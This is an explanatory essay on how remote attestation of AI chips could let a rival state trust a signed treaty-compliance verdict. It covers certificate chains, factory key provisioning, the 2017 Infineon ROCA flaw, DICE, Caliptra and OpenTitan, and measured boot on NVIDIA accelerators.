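# Remote attestation of AI chips: how a rival state could trust a signed compliance verdict

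## What a signed verdict has to prove to a rival state

In remote attestation, a computer sends a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and the software it runs. Companies use it to decide which laptops may join a network and which rented servers may receive confidential data. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy have proposed a harder use, in which AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models, would help verify an international treaty. Each chip would check its own activity against an agreed rule and sign the result for a foreign government to read.

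Suppose one such chip sits in a data centre in the host state, whose government controls the building and the machines. The agreed rule might cap the computation used to train any one model. On Monday the chip's secure element, an isolated part of the chip or its board that holds keys and signs messages, signs a report giving the previous week's result as "pass". The report goes to the verifying state, a rival of the host state, or to a treaty body that acts for the rival. Officials there did not make the chip and cannot watch it work. They also know that a host state that had broken the rule would want to send them the same message.

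The verdict is the pass or fail result. The attestation report is the signed message that contains the verdict and identifies the chip and its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 or 384 bits, called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under the standard functions now in use. If the verifying state holds the hash of an approved firmware file, it can use the hash to recognise that file, and changing a single bit of the file would change the hash.

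A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature from the key and the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly this message. A valid signature therefore shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed the message. It does not show whether the message is true or where the key was at the time.

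A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, such as "this public key belongs to chip 48213". The issuer that signs it is called a certificate authority. Checking the signature requires the authority's own public key, which may come in another certificate signed by a higher authority. This is a certificate chain, and NVIDIA already runs one for its data-centre chips. The root key is at the top of the chain. No higher authority vouches for it, so the verifier has to obtain its public half by some other route and decide to accept it. Whoever holds the private half can issue certificates for chips that do not exist, and every check further down the chain will succeed.

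### Who does what

The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023. It divides attestation into roles that fit any processor and any protocol. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote it with companies in mind, but the roles also apply to a treaty.

| Role | Task | Who would fill it under a treaty |
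|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The secure element of the chip in the host state |
| Endorser | Vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign, usually through a certificate | The chipmaker by default; possibly a joint authority |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes that approved firmware must match | The chipmaker by default; possibly the parties together, after a review of the firmware |
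| Verifier | Appraises the evidence against the endorsements, the reference values and a policy | A technical agency of the verifying state, or the treaty body |
| Relying party | Acts on the outcome of that appraisal | The government of the verifying state |

The chip checks whether the host state kept the rule and reports the result as its verdict. The verifier then decides separately whether to believe the report, and it can reject a "pass" even if the signature is valid. Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party treat a device as non-compliant until an authentic appraisal shows otherwise, so a missing report counts against the host state.

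One organisation may hold several roles, and in commercial practice the manufacturer is typically both endorser and reference value provider. A customer who buys a chip already relies on its maker, so this arrangement requires little extra trust. Under a treaty, however, a single company subject to one state's laws would vouch both that the chip is genuine and that its firmware is the right firmware.

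The parties could also negotiate who acts as verifier. A treaty body could appraise each report once and give the result to every party. Each government would then need to rely on only one institution, but would have to trust its appraisals completely. A state with the technical means may prefer to appraise the reports itself.

### What has to be true behind a "pass"

The verifying state has good reason to believe Monday's verdict only if all of these claims hold:

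1. **A genuine chip produced the report.** The maker built it to the agreed design, and it is one of the chips that the host state declared. A maker's certificate may show only that a chip belongs to a product line. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that wants to admit the laptops it owns, and not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.
2. **Nobody else has the signing key.** With a copy of the key, an ordinary server could sign "pass" every week while the chip did something else entirely.
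3. **The chip ran approved firmware.** It has to have done so for the whole week. Firmware that is present only when the verifying state asks for a report proves little about the days in between.
4. **The verdict came from the agreed rule.** Genuine firmware with an altered threshold in its settings could honestly report a pass on a weaker rule than the one in the treaty.
5. **The result is recent.** The usual device is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifying state sends and the chip must include in the report. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed after receiving it. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, the values under the signature may be much older.
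6. **No later revocation applies.** Revocation is a declaration that a key, a certificate or a firmware version is no longer acceptable. A flaw that comes to light in June can undermine a verdict that the verifying state accepted in May.

The signature can be mathematically valid even if any of these six claims is false. If officials were 95 per cent confident in each claim, and the claims were independent, their confidence in the verdict would be about 74 per cent (0.95 to the sixth power). These figures are only an illustration, and the claims are not independent, since a corrupt chipmaker could make several of them false at once.

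The same dependence appears in more modest uses of attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to software that scores funding applications, and the strength of the evidence still depends on the protected hardware, how fresh the list of approved hashes is, and trust in the hardware vendor's attestation service. A research funder can trust the vendor, but the verifying state may have no basis for doing so.

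### When the owner is the suspect

Today's attestation products grew out of confidential computing, a set of hardware features that let a customer run work on a rented machine without exposing it to the machine's operator. The customer distrusts the operator's software but usually trusts the operator to prevent physical tampering with the servers. For example, *TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking attestation evidence, assumes that the cloud provider may control the operating system, the virtualisation layer and the network, but cannot make the attestation function misreport the state of the machine. It also assumes that the certificates behind the hardware are secure.

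Those assumptions are sensible enough for a cloud company. It would risk losing other customers if it cheated, and it often buys its chips from a separate vendor that would have to join in the fraud.

Under a treaty, the chip's owner is the party under suspicion, and it has the chip for years. It can buy extra units, destroy them in a laboratory to learn how they work, and use what it learns to attack the chips that report to the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes some attacks possible, so an organisation may trust a device on its own premises but not the same model in someone else's hands. Their remedy is to endorse only the devices one owns, which doesn't help a verifying state because it owns none of the chips it needs to check.

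The chipmaker may also be under pressure. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a case in which hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude against the verifier as part of a coordinated government effort. This rules out the usual method in computer security, which is to find one party in the supply chain that everybody can trust and build from there. Many of the security specialists they interviewed said this was not the threat they normally work on.

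How far a rival state can trust a chip's certificates depends on whether the chip's maker answers to the government being checked. If an American company designed the accelerator and it runs in China, Beijing has little hold over the designer, so Washington can have some confidence in the certificates. China, in turn, would worry that the company could forge a "fail" or hide a surveillance function in the firmware. The maker does answer to the government being checked when a Huawei chip runs in China, or when an NVIDIA chip runs in the United States and a Chinese agency reads the reports. A reciprocal treaty would probably involve all of these cases.

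The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, wrote in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that opaque hashes mean nothing to a customer if a nation state compels the cloud provider to deploy compromised software. The hash will still match, because the provider chose the reference value. The group proposes tying each hash to an independent audit or publishing the software so that anyone can inspect it. A treaty could use either method for firmware, but neither helps if the fault is in the silicon. In discussing a data centre that rival states would both trust, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats hidden hardware backdoors as highly relevant to states, although most security work can ignore them. It might take years of collaboration to become confident that none of the many firms in the chip supply chain had introduced a weakness.

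### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

If the owner has plenty of time to attack the chip, the treaty needs a standard for how well the chip must resist tampering. A tamper-proof device defeats the attack or destroys its secrets before the attacker reaches them. A tamper-evident device may fail to stop the attack, but the attack leaves a mark that an inspector can find later, just as a broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container of nuclear material.

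Ansari (2026) argues for the more modest standard in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of twenty proposed mechanisms, based on what different adversaries can do. Companies that want to avoid licensing costs will mostly attack firmware and software logic, which known techniques can deal with. Well-funded non-state groups can buy equipment that infers a key from a chip's power consumption or disrupts its calculations with sudden voltage changes. States have laboratories that can strip a chip open, probe its wiring and re-cut its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari does not expect governance hardware to withstand such an attack, but each chip must be attacked individually, and doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible even for a state. So against a state, it is enough that tampering leaves evidence that can be found by inspectors, by laboratory examination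 of chip cross-sections, or through discrepancies in a registry. The International Atomic Energy Agency works to much the same standard.

If the host state has tampered with a fraction *f* of its chips and inspectors examine *n* at random, their chance of picking at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If one chip in a hundred is altered, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including an altered chip. The same sample would have a 97 per cent chance of missing a single altered chip among 10,000. But the rules that Baker and colleagues have in mind concern thousands of chips running for months, so one false verdict would hide very little of that activity.

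The argument is good, but it holds only under three conditions. First, inspectors must have access. Baker and colleagues require start-up protections that are at least tamper-evident, and add that anything short of tamper-proof calls for random inspections. The signature was meant to replace visits by inspectors, but would then depend on them. Second, the attack must leave a mark, and measuring a chip's power draw from outside may not leave one. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a commercial component that holds keys. Third, the chip must have been sound to begin with. Ansari regards a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture as the more serious threat from states, because it would spread through a whole production run. An inspector looking for signs of later tampering would find nothing wrong with such a chip.

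### Where the proposals stand

No treaty relies on a chain of this kind. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Four include some form of on-chip verification, and seven call for on-site inspectors. The draft text of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes on-chip mechanisms alongside tamper-proof cameras and inspectors. If the available methods cannot give sufficient assurance, it requires the chips to be switched off and verifiably kept off. Under such a clause, the host state would lose the use of its hardware if the other side could not believe the verdict.

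Ansari rates attestation on existing commercial hardware as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Attestation that could resist a state with physical access is rated "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings are based on Ansari's own reading of the published literature, without a panel of experts, and classified work may be further along. Baker and colleagues reach a similar view from 18 expert interviews. They describe the hardware security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved, though they allow that existing mechanisms might be secure enough. If they are not, fixing the problem is expensive, because a hardware flaw usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million NVIDIA H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

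*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, and lists several technical problems that remain open. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to avoid relying on any processor that both sides trust. Its method produces raw evidence of how a cluster used its computing power, and the verifying state would still have to determine from that evidence whether the host state had complied.

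## How a chip gets its identity key at manufacture

The first two claims behind Monday's "pass" are that a genuine chip signed it and that nobody else has the signing key. Both depend on two steps in the factory, perhaps years before the treaty existed. The chip acquired its device identity key, a private key that it keeps for life, and the chipmaker signed a certificate for the matching public key. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers this the hardest part of attestation hardware to accept. Anyone who has the chip's key, or can get a certificate for their own key, can produce valid reports about any firmware without possessing the chip.

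### From wafer to certificate

An advanced chip usually passes through at least two factories. A foundry makes many copies of it on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A packaging and test house then mounts each copy, called a die, in a package and tests it. The chipmaker whose name is on the product may own neither factory.

OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs secure elements, has published a procedure for this. In OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, of which a Google code repository holds a copy, a chip that makes its own secret goes through these steps:

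1. **Wafer test.** A test machine unlocks each die, checks its circuits and writes a device identifier into memory that accepts only one writing. The identifier is a 256-bit number and is not secret. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, it may contain the wafer lot number and the die's coordinates, so the chipmaker can trace a finished chip to its place on the wafer.
2. **Transport.** The machine can lock the die again, so that nobody on the way to the test house can use its test functions without a password-like token.
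3. **Package test.** A second machine unlocks the chip, tests it and moves it into its production state.
4. **Creation of the secret.** The chip generates its secret and computes a key pair from it. It sends the public key through the test machine to a server on the factory floor. Attached to the server is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and signs with them.
5. **Certificate.** The server checks that the public key came from the chip, and signs a certificate with one of the chipmaker's intermediate keys. The chip stores the certificate, and the server sends a copy to an online registry.

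Each company holds part of the record. The foundry knows which wafers it made and how many dies were on each. The test house has the identifiers and test results, and the chipmaker has the certificates and the list of those it has revoked. An inspector with access to all three could check that the number of working dies equals the number of certificates plus the number of chips scrapped. Too many certificates would suggest that some identities were issued without a chip. However, the totals would still match if someone had copied a chip's secret, because copying adds nothing to these records.

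Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the result of this process in NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. The chip's identity key is stored in fuses, tiny links that can be set only once, and only one security processor on the chip can read them. NVIDIA's "Provisioner" authority signs the identity certificate, and two more NVIDIA certificates are above it in the chain. NVIDIA publishes only a high-level account of the system. Inspecting the fuses would not show whether the key came from inside the chip or from a machine next to it.

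### Three ways to create the secret

In **injection**, a factory security module generates a random number and sends it to the chip, which stores it. This suits chips without a good random number generator of their own. In the OpenTitan version, the chip first creates a temporary key pair, and the server encrypts the secret with the temporary public key, so the test machine between them handles only encrypted data. But the server has the secret in readable form when it generates it. Whoever operates the server or wrote its software could therefore have kept a copy, and so could the chipmaker that controls them both. Inspecting the chip would not reveal whether anyone did. Inspecting the server might show what software it runs now, but that is weak evidence of what it ran when it generated the secret, perhaps years earlier.

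**The chip can generate its own key.** A circuit turns electrical noise into random bits, the chip writes them into its fuses, and only the public key leaves the chip. If everything works as described, only one copy of the secret ever exists. But someone could read the secret through a test port before the factory closes it, and that would leave no trace. The designer could also rig the generator by replacing the noise with an encryption of the chip's public identifier under a key that only the designer knows. The output would pass every statistical test, and the designer could recompute any chip's secret from its identifier. A laboratory might find such a circuit by comparing the silicon with the published design, but that comparison is difficult.

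A **physically unclonable function** derives the secret from accidental differences between chips. In one common type, each cell in a block of memory tends to settle at a particular value, 0 or 1, at power-on because its transistors are not perfectly matched. The resulting pattern differs between chips but is nearly the same each time a given chip powers on. At enrolment, the chip saves error-correcting data, which it later uses to rebuild exactly the same key despite small changes in the pattern. The chip holds no key while it is switched off, so photographing its fuses would not reveal one.

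Gloria Z mentions physical unclonable functions as the possible exception to the rule that a verifier has to trust someone about where a key came from. That seems too hopeful for a treaty, because although the physical pattern is hard to clone, the key computed from it is an ordinary number. If the firmware used at enrolment sends that number to someone, they can produce valid signatures in the chip's name.

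| Method | Who could have a copy | What a later inspection could find |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | The operator or programmer of the factory server; the chipmaker | Nothing on the chip; possibly traces in the server's software and logs |
| Generation on the chip | The designer of a rigged generator; anyone with test access before the factory closed it | The rigged circuit, in principle; no trace of a reading through the test port |
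| Unclonable function | Whoever controlled the firmware at enrolment; the designer of a hidden read-out path | The read-out path, in principle; no trace of an earlier reading |

Generating the key on the chip is the best starting point of the three, because no outside machine has to hold the secret. But every chip then depends on its own generator, which led to a serious failure in 2017.

### The Infineon flaw of 2017

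Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that a software library on security chips from the German maker Infineon had been generating weak keys since at least 2012. The attack became known as ROCA. It concerned RSA, a signature and encryption method in which the public key contains the product of two large secret primes. To find primes quickly, the library gave each one the form

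*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537<sup>*a*</sup> mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of the first several dozen primes. An attacker knows *M*, and only *k* and *a* vary. The prime therefore contained much less randomness than its length suggested, and the attacker could work out the private key from the public one. For a 2048-bit key this took at most about 140 years of computing on a single processor core. Spread over many rented machines, it would have cost $20,000 to $40,000. The chips had passed formal security certification.

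The researchers confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the real total might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Estonia had issued roughly 750,000 affected identity cards. In November 2017 it suspended their certificates, and holders loaded new keys of a different type, online or at a government office. Computer makers distributed firmware updates for affected security chips, and users then had to generate new keys. Yubico replaced its affected login tokens.

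A quick calculation on the public key alone was enough to identify the weak keys, so a verifying state that holds the registry of public keys could test every chip for a known flaw of this kind. The test would not catch the deliberately rigged generator described above, which leaves no visible pattern. The Estonian remedy would also be harder to repeat, because the cards could generate new keys but a secret in one-time fuses cannot be changed.

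### The unique device secret

Many newer chips recompute their identity key each time they start instead of storing it. They follow a Trusted Computing Group scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which derives the keys from a random number called the unique device secret.

When the chip powers on, it first runs a small program in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. This program, or the hardware working with it, is the only thing that can use the unique device secret. It takes a hash of the next piece of code and combines the two:

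first derived secret = HMAC(unique device secret, hash of the next code).

HMAC is a hash function with a secret key mixed in. Nobody can compute the output without the key or recover the key from the output. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a Google-hosted specification, gives HMAC as the simple form of the calculation and calls the result the compound device identifier (CDI). The chip then blocks access to the unique device secret until the next power-on and passes only the derived CDI to the code that follows, so an attacker who takes over that code still cannot get the device secret.

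The chip can generate a key pair by using a secret as the seed of a fixed procedure. The same seed always gives the same pair, so the chip regenerates its identity key at every start instead of storing it. Designs differ in what they mix with the secret before this step. The chip derives further keys, which depend on the firmware, from the first derived secret in the same way.

This design protects well against malicious firmware, but not against someone who copied the unique device secret in the factory. Hashes of approved firmware are not secret, so that person could run the chip's calculations on an ordinary computer and derive every later key, including those that are supposed to exist only when the chip runs approved code. They could then forge both the firmware measurements and the verdict.

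### How Caliptra and OpenTitan do it

Ansari reports that the designers of the "guarantee processor" for AI chips recommend building it on OpenTitan or Caliptra. Caliptra is an open-source block, about a quarter of a square millimetre in area, that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that maintains it, first released the specification in March 2024 and issued version 2.0 in July 2025. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to the specification.

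A Caliptra chip moves through a series of lifecycle states that it records in fuses, and it cannot return to an earlier one. The 512-bit secret seed for its identity key is created in the manufacturing state, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. The chip's own random number generator can produce the seed, or an outside security module can supply it, so a verifying government cannot tell which method the chipmaker used just from knowing that the chip uses Caliptra. The fuses store the seed encrypted. At start-up, the hardware decrypts it with a key built into the design, derives the identity key and erases the decrypted seed.

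The chip produces a certificate signing request that contains its public key. The test machine passes the request to the security module, which signs the certificate. The test machine then moves the chip to its production state, in which ordinary debug access is closed.

The weak point is the path between the chip and the module. CHIPS Alliance admits that under version 1.0, an attacker on that path could submit a request with their own public key. The module would sign it, giving the attacker a valid certificate for a key that was never inside a chip. Version 2.0 protects the request with an HMAC tag, which the module checks before signing. The chip and the module must share a key for this, so the verifying state has to ask who else has that key.

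OpenTitan has a similar check. Its chip attaches a tag to the exported public key, and the factory server verifies the tag with a key that the chip and server both derive from an "authentication function". OpenTitan does not publish the parameters of this function, even though the certificate relies on it to tie a public key to a real chip. Its security model also assumes that the foundry and the test house will not collude to defeat the check. A company that buys from two independent suppliers can reasonably assume this, but a rival state cannot if both factories answer to the host state or to a government allied with it.

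OpenTitan makes the identity key harder to copy by deriving it from both the root secret in one-time memory and a value built into the logic gates of that hardware revision. A thief at the test house who had only the root secret could not compute the key, but the foundry could supply the missing value because it manufactures the gates. OpenTitan's specification also includes the chip's debug and life-cycle state in the calculation, so returning a chip to a test mode changes its identity.

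Both designs are open to inspection, which is an advantage over a proprietary one. But CHIPS Alliance puts security during manufacturing outside the scope of the specification, even though it describes that security as critical for the secret. Its provisioning guide does the same for the factory's infrastructure. The published documents only describe what an honest factory would do, so a state verifying the treaty would also need evidence of what the actual factory did.

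### One certificate, an unknown number of copies

CHIPS Alliance lists four properties of an ideal device identity: outsiders cannot alter it, impersonate it, clone it to other devices or extract its private key. A certificate shows only that the chipmaker, or someone with its signing key, vouched for a public key at some point, so it does not prove any of these properties.

Some manufacturing mistakes show up in the registry. If a Caliptra factory put the same seed in two chips, both would produce the same public key, and anyone who sorted the registry would see the duplicate. OpenTitan mixes the device identifier into the key derivation, so two chips with the same root secret would have different public keys and the registry would not reveal the mistake.

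A copy of a chip's secret outside the registry is much worse. Suppose a server in the host state holds the secret of chip 48213. The verifying state sends a nonce, and the server returns a signed "pass" that includes it. The signature is mathematically the same kind the chip would have made. If the real chip never answers, the verifying state has no conflicting report to compare it with. More challenges won't help, because they test whether the other side has the key, and the server has it.

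As with forged certificates, which side benefits depends on which government the chipmaker answers to. Neither government can rule out a copy of the key by examining the certificate, and an honest chipmaker can't easily prove that it kept none. It can show that its current equipment retains no keys, but no test can rule out a copy elsewhere.

Caliptra's identity key cannot be renewed, and its factory identity certificate expires in the year 9999. A secret that someone copied in 2026 would therefore work for as long as the chip remained in the treaty's register.

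### Witnesses, shared randomness and a second key

The parties could send inspectors to the factory. Before a production run, the inspectors would check the server's software and disconnect any link that could carry secrets out. They would then stay until the last chip was locked. Inspection works best when each chip generates its own key, because no secret should leave the chip and any traffic beyond public keys, certificates and test data would be suspicious. If keys are injected instead, the inspectors would have to trust what happens inside the security module.

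Witnesses cannot see a rigged generator working inside the chip, and they can do nothing about chips that left the factory before they arrived. The number of chips is also a problem, since an accelerator line may produce millions. Inspectors could watch a separate secure element more easily than a whole accelerator. Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider retrofitting such components to existing accelerators in *Part II*, the technical volume of a study on guarantee hardware. They warn that this may need additional supply chain security, because the part is added after the accelerator is made, and that an attacker may find it easier to separate the two.

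Another remedy is to let several parties contribute to the secret. In the simplest version, the chip, the chipmaker and each government supply a random number of the same length, and the chip combines them bit by bit with the exclusive-or operation:

*s* = *r*<sub>chip</sub> ⊕ *r*<sub>maker</sub> ⊕ *r*<sub>A</sub> ⊕ *r*<sub>B</sub>.

If one contribution is truly random and stays secret, nobody without it can predict the result. Each party has to commit to its number before seeing the others, or the last party could choose the result. But a dishonest chip could ignore the contributions and use a secret that its designer already knows. The governments couldn't tell, because they would see only a public key.

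With elliptic-curve keys, the verifying state can check that a chip has added the state's random number to its private key. The private key is a number *x*, and the public key is *P* = *x* · *G*, where *G* is a fixed public point on a curve. Computing *P* from *x* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to compute *x* from *P*. The chip first publishes *P*. The verifying state then sends it a random number *r* in encrypted form, and the chip adopts *x* + *r* as its new private key. The verifying state can confirm that the new public key equals *P* + *r* · *G*. A designer who had predicted *x* still couldn't work out the new private key without *r*, and neither could the verifying state without *x*.

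Shared randomness would make a copy of the original secret useless, including one from a rigged generator, but it would not stop a chip designed to leak the new key later. Common elliptic-curve signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, and anyone who knows that number can calculate the private key from that one signature. A malicious chip could choose numbers that its designer can predict, and so leak its key through the reports it sends to the verifying state. That state would therefore still need to check the chip's design.

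Caliptra already offers a version of the third remedy, a second key added after delivery. The chip has another 256 bits of one-time fuses for what CHIPS Alliance calls field entropy. The buyer fills some or all of them with random data, and at the next reset the chip derives a new identity from both the factory secret and the added data. Someone who copied the factory secret earlier cannot compute the new key. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes a comparable "owner identity", which the chip creates at a change of ownership and the owner's certificate authority can endorse. This identity changes when the owner's first boot code changes, so a treaty register would have to track those updates.

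In commercial use, the owner adds this data to protect itself against the supply chain. Under a treaty, the owner is the host state, and if its technicians choose the data, they may keep a copy. The verifying state's inspectors would therefore have to supply the data, over a connection that the host state cannot record. Forging a report would then require both the factory secret and the inspectors' data. A chipmaker and a host state working together would have only the factory secret, unless they extracted the inspectors' data from the chip. If the chipmaker answered to the verifying state, the host state would have to worry about a forged "fail", because the chipmaker and the verifying state would have both.

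CHIPS Alliance assumes that the attacker may already have the factory secret, so at first registration the old key cannot be the only proof that the second key comes from the real chip. If it were, a hidden server could register a forged second key in the chip's place. The inspectors therefore need the chip in front of them during registration, with wiring and equipment they trust, and afterwards they should accept only the keys on their own list. Another reason to keep a list is that there is no general service for revoking second keys. The method does not protect a chip if someone obtains its fuse data after registration, for example when the chip goes back to the maker for repair.

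Of these remedies, only the second key could help with chips already in service, and only if they were designed to accept one. For older accelerators without that feature, the parties would have to largely trust the maker's account of the factory or add a new secure element.

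## How boot code and firmware are measured

Even if the factory did everything correctly and nobody copied the secret in chip 48213, the chip's signature doesn't show which program requested it. If the host state loaded altered firmware that reports "pass" every week, the chip could sign those reports with its genuine key. The verifying state therefore needs evidence of which code the chip ran, and the chip has to record that evidence before the code can interfere.

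### Secure boot and measured boot

A modern chip starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads a larger one, which loads the next, until the full firmware is running. With secure boot, the chip runs each later stage only if its code has a valid signature from an approved key. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators, for example, run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

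This protects the chip's owner against outsiders installing malicious firmware, but it does little for a rival government. The check happens inside the chip, and nobody outside sees the result. According to wolfSSL's *Measured Boot using wolfBoot*, even software that runs later on the same machine gets no information about whether the machine started in a good state. The chip also accepts anything the chipmaker has signed, unless another mechanism blocks it. That could include an older release with a known flaw, or a special version the chipmaker wrote at its government's request.

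In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage's code before running it, and stores the hash where later code cannot erase it. The secure element then signs and sends out the stored hashes. A special version of the code made for the host state would pass secure boot if the chipmaker had signed it, but its hash would not be on the list the two states had agreed on.

A treaty chip should have both secure boot, which keeps most bad code from running, and measured boot, which lets the other side see which of the signed versions ran.

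Neither method covers the first program, because no earlier code can check it. If that program records a false hash for the second one, nothing later in the chain will correct the error. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges this limit in DICE, the scheme that derives a chip's keys from its unique device secret. A maker may update the engine that performs the first calculation, but the update doesn't show up in the result, so the verifier has to trust it. The verifying state would do better to require that the first program be in read-only memory, and to examine it there.

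### The register method

The older form of measured boot uses a Trusted Platform Module, the key-holding component mentioned earlier, which contains special registers for measurements. Software cannot write a chosen value into one of these registers. It can only "extend" the register, by the rule that Haab (2025), in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, gives in slightly more general form:

new value = H(old value || hash of next code).

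H is a hash function, and the two bars mean the chip joins the values end to end. The register resets to a known value, usually zero, each time the machine starts.

A toy example with three-digit numbers shows how this works. Instead of using a real hash function, it takes each new value from the last three digits of the hash of the next code plus 31 times the old value. The boot code's hash is 412 and the approved firmware's is 305.

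- Start: 000
- After the boot code: 0 × 31 + 412 = 412
- After the firmware: 412 × 31 + 305 = 13077, so the register holds 077

If the host state loads altered firmware with the hash 306, the register ends at 078 and the verifying state sees the wrong number. The altered firmware is running by then and can extend the register again, but it cannot directly reset it. In the toy version, it could still restore 077 by extending the register with 659, because 78 × 31 + 659 = 3077. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that the calculation works in only one direction, so software cannot remove a measurement.

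The final value doesn't show which pieces of code produced it, so the machine also keeps a log of everything it measured. The log sits in ordinary memory, where the host state could edit it, so the verifying state runs the logged hashes through the formula and checks that the result matches the signed register value. UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* describes this use of the registers, in which the log may contain almost anything as long as its hashes reproduce the register value.

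Putting everything into one register can also make the verifying state's list of acceptable values much longer. If a chip has ten settings and each has two acceptable values, a single register could end at any of 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 acceptable values. With a separate record for each setting, the verifying state needs only 20 hashes. According to Gu and colleagues, the attestation report of NVIDIA's H100 has 64 separate records, each with the hash of one component or configuration.

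### DICE layering

DICE puts the measurement into the key itself. The chip combines its unique device secret with the hash of the first changeable code, as the previous section described, and each later stage repeats the step:

next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of next code).

KDF stands for key derivation function, and HMAC can serve as one. Each stage also generates a key pair from its own secret.

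The same toy rule works here, but it starts from the chip's secret instead of zero. The table compares the register with two DICE chips whose secrets are 650 and 651.

| Code measured | Register | DICE chip with secret 650 | DICE chip with secret 651 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code (412) | 412 | 562 | 593 |
| Then approved firmware (305) | 077 | 727 | 688 |
| Or altered firmware (306) | 078 | 728 | 689 |

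DICE values differ from chip to chip and must stay secret, whereas the register value is the same on any two machines that run the same code and can be public. With real functions, a small change in the code would give an unrelated result, so altered firmware could not compute 727 from 728. It therefore never obtains the key that approved firmware would have used.

The verifying state cannot compute these secrets, so it needs another way to connect a public key with a piece of firmware. The earlier stage has just measured the next piece of code, so it can sign a certificate that contains both that code's hash and the new public key. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes such an arrangement for the BlueField-3 network processor. One certificate field contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and another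 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

According to Electronic Design's *TCG Rolls the DICE for Automotive Security*, a change in one layer produces new secrets for that layer and every later one, even if the later code is unchanged. A treaty register that listed attestation keys would therefore need new entries for every chip after each firmware update. But an attacker who had stolen a later layer's secret could not calculate its replacement.

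### The start-up order on NVIDIA's Hopper accelerators

An NVIDIA accelerator contains several small processors that start and protect the main chip. The table below shows "roughly" the order in which trust passes between them on Hopper chips, according to an NVIDIA engineer's answer to *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* on the company's developer forum. The rest of the table combines this answer with the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* and the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues.

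| Stage | What happens | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| External root of trust, if the board has one | A separate chip checks the firmware of the FSP and loads it | Forum answer |
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts from read-only memory, checks its own firmware a second time, then checks the first part of the GSP's firmware | Forum answer for the second check; kernel documentation and open driver code for the rest |
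| GPU System Processor (GSP) | The first part of its firmware checks and starts the second part, which manages the GPU | Kernel documentation and open driver code |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Starts after the GSP | Forum answer; the handover is hidden inside the chip |

The two parts of the GSP's firmware usually come with the driver. At each start, the driver puts them in the server's ordinary memory and sends the FSP the location of the first part, along with a hash, a signature and the public key for checking the signature. Presumably the FSP compares that key with something built into the chip, since otherwise anyone could supply their own key. The host state controls the server, so it can load any release that the chip still accepts. The verifying state would be able to learn which release the host loaded only from the measurement.

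The sources do not fully agree on SEC2's role in booting. The Linux kernel documentation describes no role for it in the secure boot of Hopper or its successor, Blackwell. Gu and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's driver that on Blackwell, SEC2 can start the GSP, which reverses the order in the forum answer.

Gu and colleagues also found conflicting accounts of which processor produces the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk assigned attestation to the FSP, while the company's patents assign it to SEC2. The engineer on the forum wrote that a partition of the GSP signs the message. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between the FSP and SEC2 unimportant for security because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts NVIDIA, but a rival state would want to review the firmware of every processor that can reach the signing key. Until it knows which processors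 those are, it has to review the firmware of all of them.

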